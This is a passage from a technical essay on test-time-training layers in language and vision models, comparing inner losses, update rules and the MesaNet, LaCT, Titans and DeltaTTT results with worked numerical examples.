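| Without its normaliser and extra processing of the input | 15.23 |
| The same computation, written as a TTT layer | 15.23 |
| With learned starting weights | 15.27 |
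| With normalisation and the added input in f | 14.05 |
| With groups of 16 tokens | 12.35 |
| With a learned, token-dependent rate | 11.99 |
| With the surrounding architecture of Mamba | 11.09 |

Perplexity falls by 4.82 in total. Decisions about the architecture and the update account for 4.50 of this, and the learned learning rate for 0.36. The learned starting weights raise perplexity by 0.04, although the later versions could not train stably without them. In the 2023 image experiments, learning the starting weights raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points without normalisation in the decoder and by 0.8 points with it, so the value of one choice can depend on another.

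The outer loop learned θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q in every version in the table, so these results do not show how much learning the task itself helps. A fair test of Sun and colleagues' main reason for learning the task would need a version with the projections set by hand.

### The same loss with a different update

Designers still make real choices, and some of them leave the loss alone. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, keep the squared-error loss, with learned projections for the key and the value, but they change what the layer does with the gradient:

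S_t = m_t S_(t-1) − η_t ∇ℓ(W_(t-1); x_t)

W_t = α_t W_(t-1) + S_t

The term S_t carries part of each update over into the next, a technique called momentum. The reasoning is that a surprising token often marks the start of an important passage, so the tokens that follow it deserve attention even if they are less surprising. The factor α_t lets old contents fade. The network computes m_t, η_t and α_t from each token, using weights learned by the outer loop.

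With momentum, the gradient of the written loss on the current token no longer determines the update by itself. In the earlier example of a one-number memory, with a key of 1, no fading and m_t at 0.5, a first token with the value 3 moves the memory from 0 to 1.5. The second token has the same key and the value 1. The gradient alone would lower the memory by 0.25, but half of the previous update, 0.75, carries over, so the memory rises to 2 and the loss on the second token rises from 0.25 to 1. A reader who knew the loss but not the update rule would have predicted that the memory would fall.

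These choices affect performance even when the formula for the inner loss stays the same. In Behrouz and colleagues' tests, the Titans memory module had a perplexity of 27.01, which rose to 28.98 without momentum and 29.04 without fading. Accuracy on a test of long texts fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum and 85.6% without fading.

### Choosing a different loss

MIRAS, the framework in *It's All Connected*, defines a layer by four choices: the loss, the shape of the memory, the rule for retaining old contents, and the algorithm that updates the memory. Behrouz and colleagues sorted existing layers by these choices and found that nearly all use the squared-error or the dot-product loss. LaCT, a 2025 design that updates its memory in very large groups of tokens, also uses the dot-product loss.

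One alternative in MIRAS raises each error to a power p, which determines how much a large error counts compared with a small one. If one entry of the prediction is off by 3 and another by 1, the loss gradient for the first is three times as large as for the second under squared error (p = 2), nine times as large at p = 3, and the same size at p = 1. Behrouz and colleagues motivate this family partly by the squared error's sensitivity to noise. But of the seven values they tested from 1 to 4, the best was 3, which gives large errors even more weight than squared error does, and the worst was 4.

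Another MIRAS layer, Yaad, uses a version of the Huber loss, which treats small errors like the squared-error loss but limits the influence of large ones. The network computes the threshold between small and large errors for each token, so designers write two forms of loss and training determines which one applies. When the threshold did not depend on the token, Yaad's average score on language tasks fell from 53.98 to 52.19. It fell further, to 50.63, when Behrouz and colleagues removed the rule for retaining old contents.

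The third layer, Memora, keeps the squared-error loss and changes the retention rule. In networks of 1.3 billion parameters, the three new layers had perplexities between 15.18 and 15.90 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet. The new layers also use a two-layer network as their memory, while Gated DeltaNet uses a matrix, so the new losses may account for only part of the improvement. In all three, the outer loop still learns the projections that produce the key and the value.

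Two other studies compared inner losses while keeping the rest of the layer the same. Han and colleagues replaced the attention layers of an image classifier with TTT layers and trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The last two columns below give the language models' prediction loss (lower is better).

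| Inner loss | Image accuracy | Language, 160M | Language, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 79.2% | 3.0380 | 2.7949 |
| Dot product | 78.9% | 3.0383 | 2.7938 |
| Root of the squared error | 78.8% | 3.0658 | 2.8041 |
| Smoothed absolute error | 78.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Absolute error | 76.5% | 3.2665 | 2.9727 |

Absolute error does worst in all three columns. According to Han and colleagues' explanation, this choice of loss by the designers limits what training can learn. The outer loop can improve θ_V only through the effect that a small change in the target has on the inner update. Suppose the memory returns 0 and the target is 3. The gradient of the squared error is −6, and it becomes −6.2 if the target rises to 3.1. The gradient of the absolute error is −1 in both cases, because it depends only on whether the prediction is too high or too low. Since a slightly different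 target leaves the update unchanged, the outer loop gets almost no information about how to adjust θ_V.

Han and colleagues look at the mixed second derivative of the loss, which measures how the gradient with respect to the prediction changes as the target changes. They conclude that losses for which this derivative is zero are unsuitable. The smoothed absolute error, for which it is zero only in some regions, falls between absolute error and the other losses.

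Tang and colleagues offer another explanation. Absolute error discards the size of the mistake, which makes the write to the memory less informative, and the root of the squared error rescales the mistakes in each group, which weakens the write. Both explanations could be right. A result in the MIRAS paper fits the point about absolute error. Behrouz and colleagues replaced the abrupt sign in its gradient with a smooth curve, which restores some of the missing information, and p = 1 was not their worst setting. Freezing θ_V could separate the two explanations, because no loss could then train the target. If training the target is the main cause of the gap, most of the gap should disappear.

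If Han and colleagues are right, designers have been choosing inner losses partly by how well training can set the target under each one. The need to learn a loss's content then limits which forms are practical.

### How much the form matters

The squared-error and dot-product losses are very different goals, yet they performed almost equally well in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The difference in prediction loss was 0.0003 for the smaller model and 0.0011 for the larger one, with a different inner loss ahead at each size. Five pairs of runs at each size also showed only a marginal difference.

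Other settings mattered much more. With the squared-error loss and no fading, lowering the learning rate's initial value from about 1 to 0.001 reduced the smaller model's prediction loss from 3.60 to 3.20. Adding fading reduced it further to 3.04. Designers chose the initial learning rate, but the outer loop could change it during training.

The form of the loss mattered more when the starting rate was high. At that rate and without fading, the dot-product loss gave 3.24, far better than the squared-error loss at 3.60. Tang and colleagues process tokens in groups of 256 and compute all the gradients in a group from the same weights. Suppose every token in a group had the same unit-length key and the same value. With the squared-error loss and a rate of 1, each token would correct the entire error, so the total correction would be 256 times too large. The gradient of the dot-product loss does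 not depend on the current weights, so an overshoot in one group cannot enlarge the correction in the next.

Researchers disagree about the best shape for the memory. Titans and Yaad both did worse when Behrouz and colleagues replaced their networks with a single matrix. Tang and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced one matrix with two in a row, which raised the prediction loss from 3.04 to 3.13. They attribute this to the same memory then having several possible internal versions, which learn differently.

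For example, suppose the memory multiplies its key by two numbers, a and b. Its outputs are the same with a = b = 1 as with a = 2 and b = 0.5. If the key is 1 and the value is 2, the error is 1 in both cases. A step that increases each number by a tenth of the other changes the output to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 in the first case and 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435 in the second. The same token therefore changes the two memories differently, even though they started with the same outputs and the same loss. In a TTT layer with such a memory, learning W_0 in the outer loop determines which of these versions the layer starts from.

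### When the memory helps to write its own targets

In all the layers so far, the matrix that produces the target stays fixed once outer training ends, so the same x in the same layer always has the same target. In Hope, an architecture from a 2025 Google project called Nested Learning, that target can change. Hope uses a self-modifying version of Titans, whose memory helps generate the values it then trains on.

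Suppose the memory is a single number, W, and the target is the memory's own current output for a value of 3, which is W × 3, held constant during each step. If W starts at 0, the target is 0 and the memory never learns anything, so the outer loop has to supply a nonzero starting weight. If W starts at 1 and the key is 1, the target is 3, and a step that removes half the error moves W to 2. When the same token arrives again, the target is 6 and W moves to 4. W would settle at 3 if the target were fixed at 3, but here the target grows whenever W does, so W never reaches it. Fading or normalisation can stop the growth, but then those rules, more than the loss, determine where the memory ends up.

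When a layer generates its own targets, designers still fix how it compares predictions with targets, the rule for generating the targets and the update algorithm, while training still supplies the starting weights. Someone with the code and the trained weights can calculate an ordinary TTT layer's target from x alone, but for a layer that generates its own targets they also need the current state of the memory, which they can reconstruct only by replaying the text up to that point.

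## Does a lower inner loss make the model better?

If the inner loss is a TTT layer's goal, a layer that reduces it further should help the network more. TTT layers do at least reduce it. Sun and colleagues measured the loss inside a 125-million-parameter network as it processed test texts of 2,048 tokens. On average, the gradient step at each token lowered the loss on that token, though never to zero. As the text went on, the loss after the step also fell further below the loss the starting weights would have given, so what the layer learned from earlier tokens helped with later ones.

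Whether a lower inner loss helps the network is hard to measure. Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of smaller groups of tokens to the larger number of gradient steps. A text of 2,048 tokens gives 128 steps in groups of 16, and effectively one as a single group. But they trained a separate network for each group size, and outer-loop training can produce different keys and values in each. It can also rescale the target, so the inner losses of separately trained networks are hard to compare. The question is better tested within one trained network, where the projections no longer change.

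### Extra steps in a finished network

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment at NVIDIA. They increased the number of inner gradient steps at inference in two trained LaCT networks, up to 64, without changing any learned parameter. One was a language model with 760 million parameters. The other, with 114 million, did view synthesis, which means drawing a scene from a new camera position after seeing it from others.

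With more steps, the inner loss improved but performance got steadily worse on both language modeling and view synthesis. The size of the decline differed a lot between the two tasks. The plot's perplexity axis runs only from about 15.2 to 15.6, so the language model's perplexity rose by roughly 3% at most. The view synthesis plot shows peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the image is closer to the real one, on an axis from 18 to 26 decibels. A drop across that whole range would mean about six times as much squared error.

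Liu and colleagues explain the result as a mismatch between training and inference. The outer loop fitted the rest of the network to a layer that takes a particular number of steps, and extra steps change what that layer computes. For example, suppose that the key is 1, the value is 2, the memory starts at zero and each step removes half the error. After one step the memory returns 1. If the next layer should output 2, training can teach it to double its input. A second step brings the memory to 1.5, which is closer to its target, but the next layer now outputs 3. As more steps reduce the inner loss from 1 towards 0, that output approaches 4 and the network's answer gets worse.

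In this example the memory at least becomes more accurate, but LaCT uses the dot-product loss, which keeps falling as the memory's output grows, even past the target value. So the experiment shows that lowering this loss hurts the network, not that a more accurate memory would.

LaCT rescales its weights after each update, which prevents this unlimited growth but makes extra steps shrink the old content. Suppose a memory of length one holds only old content, (1, 0), and each step on the new group of tokens adds (0, 1). After one step and rescaling, the memory is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of old and new. After four, it is (0.10, 0.995). The loss on the new tokens has improved from −0.71 to nearly −1, but the old content has almost disappeared. Extra steps therefore also change the balance between learning and forgetting that the outer loop had set. This could account for part of the decline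 in the language model, but the experiment cannot separate it from other kinds of mismatch.

The heading in Liu and colleagues' paper is "Better Inner Loss Leads to Worse Performance", but on their conference slide they write that a better inner loss "can hurt". The slide's wording fits the evidence better because they did not train any network to use the extra steps.

### A layer that solves for the minimum

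Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, trained networks whose layers pursue the inner loss about as hard as possible. An ordinary TTT layer takes one step on the latest token or group. Their Mesa layer uses a linear memory and looks for the weights with the lowest loss on everything read so far:

L_t(W) = ½ Σ_i ζ_ti ||W k_i − v_i||² + ½ Tr(WΛWᵀ)

The sum runs over all tokens i up to the current token t. The factor ζ_ti is the product of the forget factors γ from token i+1 to token t. Each γ is between 0 and 1, so older errors usually count for less. The last term penalises large weights, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The outer loop learns Λ and the weights that produce keys, values and forget factors.

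A layer with a fixed-size memory cannot keep all the old tokens, but it does not need them, because the loss is quadratic in W. Two running sums contain everything necessary:

G_t = γ_t G_(t-1) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

H_t = γ_t H_(t-1) + β_t k_t k_tᵀ

The network computes the write strength β_t from the current token. G_t is the memory that linear attention with forgetting would keep. H_t measures how strongly the text has used each direction among the keys, and how much the keys overlap. The best weights are G_t(H_t + Λ)⁻¹, and multiplying them by a query q gives the output.

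The layer never computes the inverse. It looks for a corrected query q* that satisfies (H_t + Λ)q* = q, and reads G with that. To find q*, it uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure from 1952:

1. Guess q* and compute the residual, which is q minus (H_t + Λ) times the guess.
2. Move the guess along the residual, by the distance that helps most in that direction.
3. Compute the new residual and add a multiple of the previous direction to it, chosen so that the next move does not undo the last one.
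4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the steps run out.

With zero steps and the plain query as the guess, q* is just q, and the layer is gated linear attention (GLA), which is linear attention with forgetting. The number of steps therefore measures how closely the output approaches that of the loss-minimising memory. (The actual program starts from a rescaled query, so its zero-step version would differ slightly from GLA.)

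A small example, without forgetting or the penalty, shows what the solver adds. The layer has read the key (1, 0) with the value 2 and the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 0. Because the keys overlap, linear attention answers the query (0.6, 0.8) with 1.2 instead of 0. One solver step, starting from the plain query, reduces the answer to 0.32, and a second makes it exactly 0. The delta rule with a step size of 1 also gets 0, but correcting the second pair changes its answer to the query (1, 0) from 2 to 1.28. The Mesa layer returns 2 for that query because its loss still includes the first pair.

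### What the extra optimization buys

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks of about 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters with 30 solver steps. They gave every competing layer the same surrounding architecture and the same data in the same order, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. After 50 billion tokens, perplexity on held-out text was:

| Parameters | GLA | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet |
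|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 16.30 | 16.17 | 16.05 | 16.05 |
| 440M | 12.61 | 12.59 | 12.44 | 12.34 |
| 1B | 10.99 | 11.01 | 10.89 | 10.83 |

The comparison with GLA comes closest to isolating the effect of the solver, because both layers produce their keys, values and gates in the same way. At 1 billion parameters, 30 steps of optimization lowered perplexity by 0.16, or about 1.5%. The gain is consistent but small for a layer that needs roughly 30 times as much arithmetic.

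The benefit was larger on tasks that depend on retrieving something from the text. On six such benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter MesaNet averaged 41.8%, compared with 39.6% for GLA and 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet. At 440 million parameters, MesaNet averaged 39.3% and GLA 36.5%. MesaNet had no advantage on reasoning questions that models can answer from a few nearby words. This is roughly what one would expect if a better-fitted memory helps on tasks that require memory. A 1-billion-parameter Transformer still scored higher on the retrieval tasks, at 52.3%, because it keeps the whole text.

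Von Oswald and colleagues also reduced the number of steps, both in training and at inference alone. When they trained networks of about 400 million parameters with fewer than 30 steps, the prediction loss rose slightly and about equally throughout the text. The increase was substantial only at 5 steps. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter network with 30 steps and used fewer at inference, the loss rose mainly late in the text. Some memories forget very little, so they accumulate overlapping keys, and the solver needs more steps to separate them. Stopping the solver for each memory once its residual was small enough avoided the problem. With a tolerance of one in ten thousand, the network performed as well as with 30 steps while using about 9 on average.

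In a trained MesaNet, minimising the inner loss more closely helps, up to the level used in training. More than 30 steps should change little, because the solver is already close to a unique minimum. LaCT has no such stopping point, and extra steps keep changing its memory.

However, minimising a loss well does not make up for choosing a poor one. The original Mesa layer, from a 2023 study, also solved for the minimum but could not train with forget factors. At 400 million parameters, its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) higher than MesaNet's. Changing which old errors count in the loss therefore made far more difference than the gap between GLA and MesaNet.

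In one test, von Oswald and colleagues' network learned parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even, only after they made the inner loss nearly irrelevant. A memory can track parity by flipping its sign at each 1, which requires a negative forget factor. But a negative factor gives some past errors a negative weight, so increasing those errors lowers the loss, and the loss may no longer have a minimum. They restored the minimum by setting Λ to about 50, which makes the penalty dominate H and the layer behave almost like GLA. The small network then solved parity perfectly. Von Oswald and colleagues regard this workaround as more of a bug than a feature because it wastes the solver, but the task evidently needed a memory that the original loss would not produce.

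### When training with the optimizer is not enough

These results suggest that harder inner optimization helps if the outer loop was trained with it, which would reconcile them. MesaNet was trained with its 30 steps from the start, whereas the rest of LaCT's network was not trained with the extra steps. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a case that this rule does not cover.

They trained two language models with 0.5 billion parameters, based on LaCT, on 92.5 billion tokens each. In the serial version, the layer computes the gradient for each group of tokens at the memory as earlier groups have left it. In the parallel version, it computes every gradient at the starting weights W_0 and adds them up:

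Serial: S_c = S_(c-1) − η∇L_c(W_(c-1))

Parallel: S_c = S_(c-1) − η∇L_c(W_0)

Here c is the group index, and W_c is S_c after normalisation. The serial version follows the loss more closely because each step accounts for what the memory already holds. With a linear memory, the squared-error loss and one token per group, the serial version is the delta rule, and the other version is linear attention if the memory starts empty.

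Both networks had their own update rule throughout training, yet the parallel one did slightly better at prediction and much better on average at finding a single fact hidden in a long text. Li and colleagues used three versions of this retrieval test, called S1, S2 and S3:

| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1.990 | 1.984 |
| Accuracy on S1 | 44.85% | 90.85% |
| Accuracy on S2 | 28.10% | 15.80% |
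| Accuracy on S3 | 11.80% | 6.95% |
| Average accuracy | 28.25% | 37.87% |

The parallel version's advantage on average comes entirely from S1, and the serial version wins on the other two tests. I would not conclude from this that following the loss less faithfully is better, but the results do show that a network can train with the more faithful optimizer from the start and still gain no consistent advantage. Similarly, networks that Liu and colleagues trained with the inner step reversed, so that it raised the loss, performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

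Li and colleagues suspect that nonlinear memories are difficult to fit in one pass. To test this, they took keys and values from a trained attention model and fitted two memories to them, a single matrix and a two-layer network. After one pass, the matrix could reach a lower error, even though the two-layer network can represent more. By the sixteenth pass, the two-layer network had the lower error when it updated in small groups. TTT layers normally make only one pass, so a memory with a lower minimum error may not get close to it.

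Their remedy, DeltaTTT, trains the memory's two matrices, A and B, on separate squared-error losses. The memory returns Bφ(A·key), where φ is a nonlinear function. Ordinary TTT would adjust both matrices together to reduce the error of that output. In DeltaTTT, A learns to predict the value directly from the key, B learns to predict the same value from φ(A·key), and each takes delta-rule steps.

With the same surrounding architecture, DeltaTTT had a training loss of 1.952 and an average retrieval accuracy of 50.47%, better than both LaCT versions. Better optimization may well be part of the reason, but DeltaTTT also changed the objective, because the joint loss never required A's own output to resemble the value. The outer loop also contributed a lot. Learning the starting weights alone raised plain DeltaNet's retrieval accuracy in this architecture from 25.00% to 40.52%. When Li and colleagues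 stopped B from updating during the text, DeltaTTT's accuracy fell to 36.02%.

Training with the optimizer therefore seems important but not sufficient. MesaNet also had a loss that covers the whole text and has a minimum, and a solver that reaches it. A more direct test would be to train LaCT networks with 2, 4 or 8 inner steps and then vary the number at inference. Von Oswald and colleagues propose something similar for MesaNet, training with a random number of steps from 0 to 30 so that one network learns to work with any number in that range, but they have not tried it.

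### A goal or a proxy?

A proxy is a measure that tracks what people want under ordinary conditions but can stop tracking it when someone optimizes it too hard. The inner loss in the LaCT experiment resembles a proxy for next-token prediction, but differs in that the outer loop never used a low inner loss as a measure of success. The outer loop trained the network around the memory that a particular update produces, and the inner loss matters because its gradient supplies that update. Lowering the loss by other means, or by more updates of the same kind, need not preserve whatever made the original update useful.

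One way to test whether "goal" is a good description is to replace the optimizer. If a system's behaviour depends on its objective, another competent method of pursuing that objective should give nearly the same result. The Mesa layer passes this test because any accurate solver would find the same weights, so someone who knows the loss, the keys and the values can work out what the memory will return without knowing how the solver works. LaCT fails because its output depends on the number of steps and on how the layer rescales its weights between them. Predicting what a LaCT memory will do therefore requires knowing the whole update procedure, not just the loss.

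Even for the Mesa layer, the inner loss defines a goal for the memory, and lowering it improves the network's predictions only to the extent that training has made it useful for them. Von Oswald and colleagues say the outer loop determines which optimization problems the layers have to solve. A falling inner loss therefore shows that the memory fits its targets better, but you still have to test the network's predictions to find out whether the network has improved.

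## Does it matter which way the inner loss points?

Liu and colleagues found that a network built around a TTT layer doesn't perform badly when the layer uses gradient ascent, at least in two designs that use the dot-product loss. Gradient ascent adds the gradient to the memory's weights instead of subtracting it, which raises the inner loss. If the inner loss is the layer's goal, ascent gives the layer the opposite goal, and the network should perform badly.

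### Training networks with the step reversed

Liu and colleagues replaced gradient descent with ascent in the inner loop and trained new networks from scratch, so the outer loop could adapt the keys, the values and everything else to the change. They did this for the two kinds of LaCT network from their experiment with extra inner steps, and for ViTTT, the image classifier that Han and colleagues built from TTT layers. In another set of networks, they kept descent but read from the memory with each token's key instead of its query.

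| Version | Language (perplexity) | View synthesis (decibels) | Images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Ascent did slightly better than descent on language and images and slightly worse on view synthesis, although it consistently raised the inner loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers do not work by storing and retrieving values. They go further on their project page, NVIDIA's *The Memorization Paradox*, where they call ascent's success "impossible under a memorization interpretation".

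A memory can still be useful when keys are used as queries, although this result seems just as awkward for the idea of a memory, since in ordinary attention a token that used its key as its query would mostly match itself. Suppose a story mentions a character twice, and both mentions have the key (1, 0). With linear attention, reading with that key at the second mention returns the sum of both values, which includes what was stored at the first. The restriction only prevents the network from storing a token under one key while looking up another. That ability apparently added little in these networks, or another component provided it. The LaCT language model is probably an example of the second case because, as Loo and colleagues note, it also has a branch of ordinary attention that covers nearby tokens.

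Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained view synthesis network with t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points on a plane. The queries and keys formed separate clusters. They argue that the layer trains its memory on one kind of input and then reads it with another, so it cannot retrieve reliably. That is a reasonable worry for LaCT's nonlinear memory, but separate clusters don't rule out retrieval in general. For example, the keys (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) are far from the queries (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) because of their last entry. Yet each query has a nonzero dot product with exactly one key, so a linear attention memory would return the right value each time. A similar plot for an ordinary attention network, which the paper doesn't include, would help to show whether the separation is unusual.

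These comparisons show that the outer loop can work with either sign of the inner loss. None of them includes a network trained without inner updates, so they don't show how much the networks gained from having a memory.

### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. It applies to any memory whose last layer is linear and has no bias, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix W and adds no constant. Everything before the last layer is a function φ with its own weights Θ:

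f(x) = W φ(x; Θ)

If the memory is a single matrix, φ just returns x. For one token with key k and query q, the derivation has three steps:

1. Let g be the gradient of the inner loss with respect to the memory's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is g φ(k)ᵀ.
2. A descent step changes W to W − η g φ(k)ᵀ. It also changes Θ, which turns φ into a slightly different function φ′.
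3. Reading the updated memory gives the output (W − η g φ(k)ᵀ) φ′(q).

Now call −ηg the effective value v̂, φ(k) the effective key k̂ and φ′(q) the effective query q̂. The output becomes:

z = (W + v̂ k̂ᵀ) q̂

This is the formula for linear attention, except that the memory starts at W instead of zero. Over a whole text, each token adds one more product to the sum:

z_t = (W_0 + Σ_i v̂_i k̂_iᵀ) q̂_t

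Momentum preserves this form and only multiplies each effective value by a factor that grows over time. If half of each update carries over into the next, the factor is 1 when the token arrives, 1.5 one token later and 1.75 two tokens later, approaching 2.

The inner loss enters the formula only through g. For the dot-product loss, g is −v, so the effective value is ηv. Gradient ascent changes it to −ηv, and the outer loop can compensate by learning a θ_V with the opposite sign. On this account, extra inner steps change the effective queries, keys and values that the rest of the network learned to use.

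Liu and colleagues point out that in the networks that use keys as queries, the effective query φ′(k) still differs from the effective key φ(k) because the update changes φ in between. They do not report testing this explanation in a layer with a single-matrix memory, where φ leaves its input unchanged. Using keys as queries there would make the effective query and key identical, so performance should drop if the explanation is right.

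### What the rewriting leaves in place

In this theorem, "linear attention" has a broader meaning than usual. In ordinary linear attention, each value depends only on its own token, but here the effective values can depend on everything the layer has read. In the two-token example from the beginning, both tokens had the key (1, 0), their values were (0, 2) and (2, 0), and each step with the squared-error loss removed half of the error. Each effective value is half of that token's error, which gives (0, 1) for the first token and (1, −0.5) for the second. They sum to (1, 0.5), which is what the memory returned before. The −0.5 partially erases the first value. The rewritten layer corrects its errors just as the original did, but the correction is now part of the effective value.

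With a nonlinear memory, φ also changes as the layer processes the text, so the effective keys and queries depend on earlier tokens too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they therefore can't write the output as a simple weighted sum over the text, and they often call the result "linear attention-like". The theorem shows that the layer's last operation has the same form as linear attention, but it leaves open whether the whole layer can do more than ordinary linear attention.

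ViTTT needs separate derivations. One part of its memory multiplies two results entry by entry instead of ending in a matrix, so it becomes linear attention with extra gates on the values and the output. The other part is a small convolution, which applies the same weights at every position of the image. This part becomes linear attention over local neighbourhoods.

LaCT is also less regular than it looks in the formula, because it orthogonalises its updates, which makes all the independent directions of an update equally strong. Liu and colleagues' formula orthogonalises each token's contribution separately, but with momentum the layer orthogonalises an accumulated sum, and the results can differ. If two tokens make the same write, orthogonalising each and then adding them gives a write of size 2, whereas orthogonalising their sum gives one of size 1.

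### Removing the parts one at a time

If these layers are close to linear attention in practice, designers should be able to remove most of their special features without losing much. Liu and colleagues did so in six steps, each applied on top of the previous ones:

| Version | Language (perplexity) | View synthesis (decibels) | Images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
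| 1. Update only the memory's last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| 2. Stop normalising the weights after each write | 16.31 | 25.93 | does not apply |
| 3. Replace the memory with a single matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| 4. Remove the learned rate for each token | 16.12 | 25.70 | does not apply |
| 5. Remove momentum | 15.97 | does not apply | does not apply |
| 6. Remove orthogonalisation | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

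(ViTTT does not orthogonalise its gradients, so in the last step they removed its gradient normalisation.)

The last version is standard linear attention, with a perplexity of 16.80. Replacing the original LaCT layer with it raises perplexity by 0.37, or about 2%. Compared with the version that updates only the last layer of the memory, which has a perplexity of 15.93, the increase is 0.87, or about 5%. The 5% figure better measures what the whole set of special features can contribute, because updating all the layers of the memory had made the original worse.

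Removing orthogonalisation, the final step, raised perplexity by 0.83, while the effects of the four earlier steps nearly cancelled out. So the language model benefited most from a feature that ordinary linear attention lacks. On view synthesis, replacing the memory network with a single matrix hurt performance most. The table has one result per version, so differences of about 0.1 in perplexity may not mean much.

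The simpler versions are also much faster. The original layer processes 4.3 million tokens per second. After the second step, a chip can process the whole text in parallel, which raises the layer's speed from 11 million to 30 million tokens per second. The entire language model trains 1.19 times as fast.

Results from other experiments are mixed on how far this simplification can go. Tang and colleagues also found that extra connections and gates inside the memory had little measurable benefit, but that a single nonlinearity helped. This fits the good results Loo and colleagues got with nonlinear memories.

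LaCT's dot-product loss contains no error to correct, so the layer was already closer to linear attention than TTT-Linear was. Its easy reduction to linear attention is therefore weak evidence about layers that correct their errors token by token.

### Two earlier equivalences

In Sun and colleagues' earlier proof for linear attention, the memory is a single matrix with the squared-error loss and a learning rate of 1/2, and the layer computes every gradient as if the memory were still empty. An empty memory predicts zero for every key, so the error for a token with key k and value v is −v, and the gradient is −2vkᵀ. Subtracting half of that from the memory adds vkᵀ. After t tokens, the memory contains the sum of the products v_i k_iᵀ, which is the state of linear attention.

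So the squared-error loss never corrects anything here, even though the same line of code defines it in a layer that does correct its predictions.

Their other theorem covers softmax attention, the kind in an ordinary Transformer. It replaces the memory with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, with more weight on the closer examples:

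f(x) = Σ_i κ(x, x_i) v_i / Σ_i κ(x, x_i)

If the weight κ is the exponential of the dot product of the query and the key, the layer computes exactly softmax attention. Suppose it has read two tokens with values 2 and 6, and the exponentials for the current query are 3 and 1. The output is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/(3 + 1) = 3.

This layer has no weights W and takes no gradient steps. "Training" it means adding a token to a list. Sun and colleagues still count it as a TTT layer under a broad definition that covers anything that can take in data and make predictions. It is also mathematically correct to describe the layer as minimising a loss, since its output, 3, is the number c that minimises 3(c − 2)² + 1(c − 6)², the weighted squared distance to the stored values. However, nobody writes that loss into a Transformer, and attention computes the average directly.

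One can rewrite some layers that follow a loss so that the loss no longer appears, and one can find a loss for a layer that was built without one. So the fact that a loss describes a layer is poor evidence that the layer has a goal in any interesting sense.

### Why the sign can disappear

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, gives the most precise explanation of why reversing the inner step had so little effect. The explanation applies to a memory with the dot-product loss and a linear last layer without a bias, whose output passes through a matrix P to the rest of the network. Hu proves that reversing the signs of the inner step, the starting weights of the memory's last layer, and P together leaves every output the same.

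One token is enough to see this when the memory is a single number W. Let the key and the query be 1, the value 2 and the learning rate 1/2. The inner loss is −2W, so its gradient is −2.

| | Descent | Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight after the step | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Inner loss before and after | −1, then −3 | 1, then 3 |
| Output projection P | 1 | −1 |
| Output | 1.5 | 1.5 |

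The inner loss falls in one network and rises in the other, but the later parts of both networks receive the same output. The ascent network stores the same token with a minus sign and removes the sign when reading.

A memory with more layers works the same way. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by W, and a starts at 1 in both networks. The gradient for a contains W as a factor. W has opposite signs in the two networks and the steps go in opposite directions, so the reversals cancel and a rises to 1.5 in both. The outputs are again equal, at 2.25. Hu proves this for any number of steps and checks it numerically over 11 steps with a nonlinear memory.

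This answers the claim that a memory cannot succeed with ascent. A layer that works entirely by storing and retrieving values has an ascent version that does so equally well, and the outer loop can find it. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that training absorbs the sign, is compatible with this, but it undermines their use of the result as evidence against memorisation, because the result would have been the same whether or not the networks were memorising. This does not show that they were memorising, and Hu does not claim to explain all the other observations, such as the effect of replacing queries with keys.

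The theorem requires that the last layer have no fixed bias, and that any other processing of the gradients and weights, such as momentum or normalisation, flip the sign of its output when the sign of its input flips. The keys, values, queries and learning rates must also stay the same. The theorem does not imply that two separate training runs will find matching solutions, so the small differences between ascent and descent in the experiments do not contradict it.

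Hu also inspected the experiments' code and found that the ascent option in ViTTT reverses only one of the memory's two parts, while the other, a convolution, still takes descent steps. The 79.61% accuracy therefore comes from a partly reversed network. The LaCT comparisons do not have this problem.

### Reversing the step in a finished network

The sign of the inner loss matters a lot when the outer loop cannot adapt. Hu changed the inner update in two trained TTT-Linear networks, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and left all learned parameters unchanged. Hu then ran the networks, which use a squared-error loss with normalisation, on 49 passages of 2,048 tokens from *War and Peace*, resetting the memory before each passage.

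Hu compared five versions of each network:

- The baseline uses the ordinary gradient.
- "Prediction removed" leaves out the part of the gradient that comes directly from the memory's own prediction and keeps the part that comes from the target.
- "Norm-matched" also leaves out the prediction, but rescales what remains to the length of the full gradient for each token. This checks whether removing the prediction hurts only because it changes the strength of the write.
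- "Ascent" reverses the gradient.
- "Frozen" takes no inner steps, so the memory keeps its starting weights.

| Version | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.77 | 11.34 |
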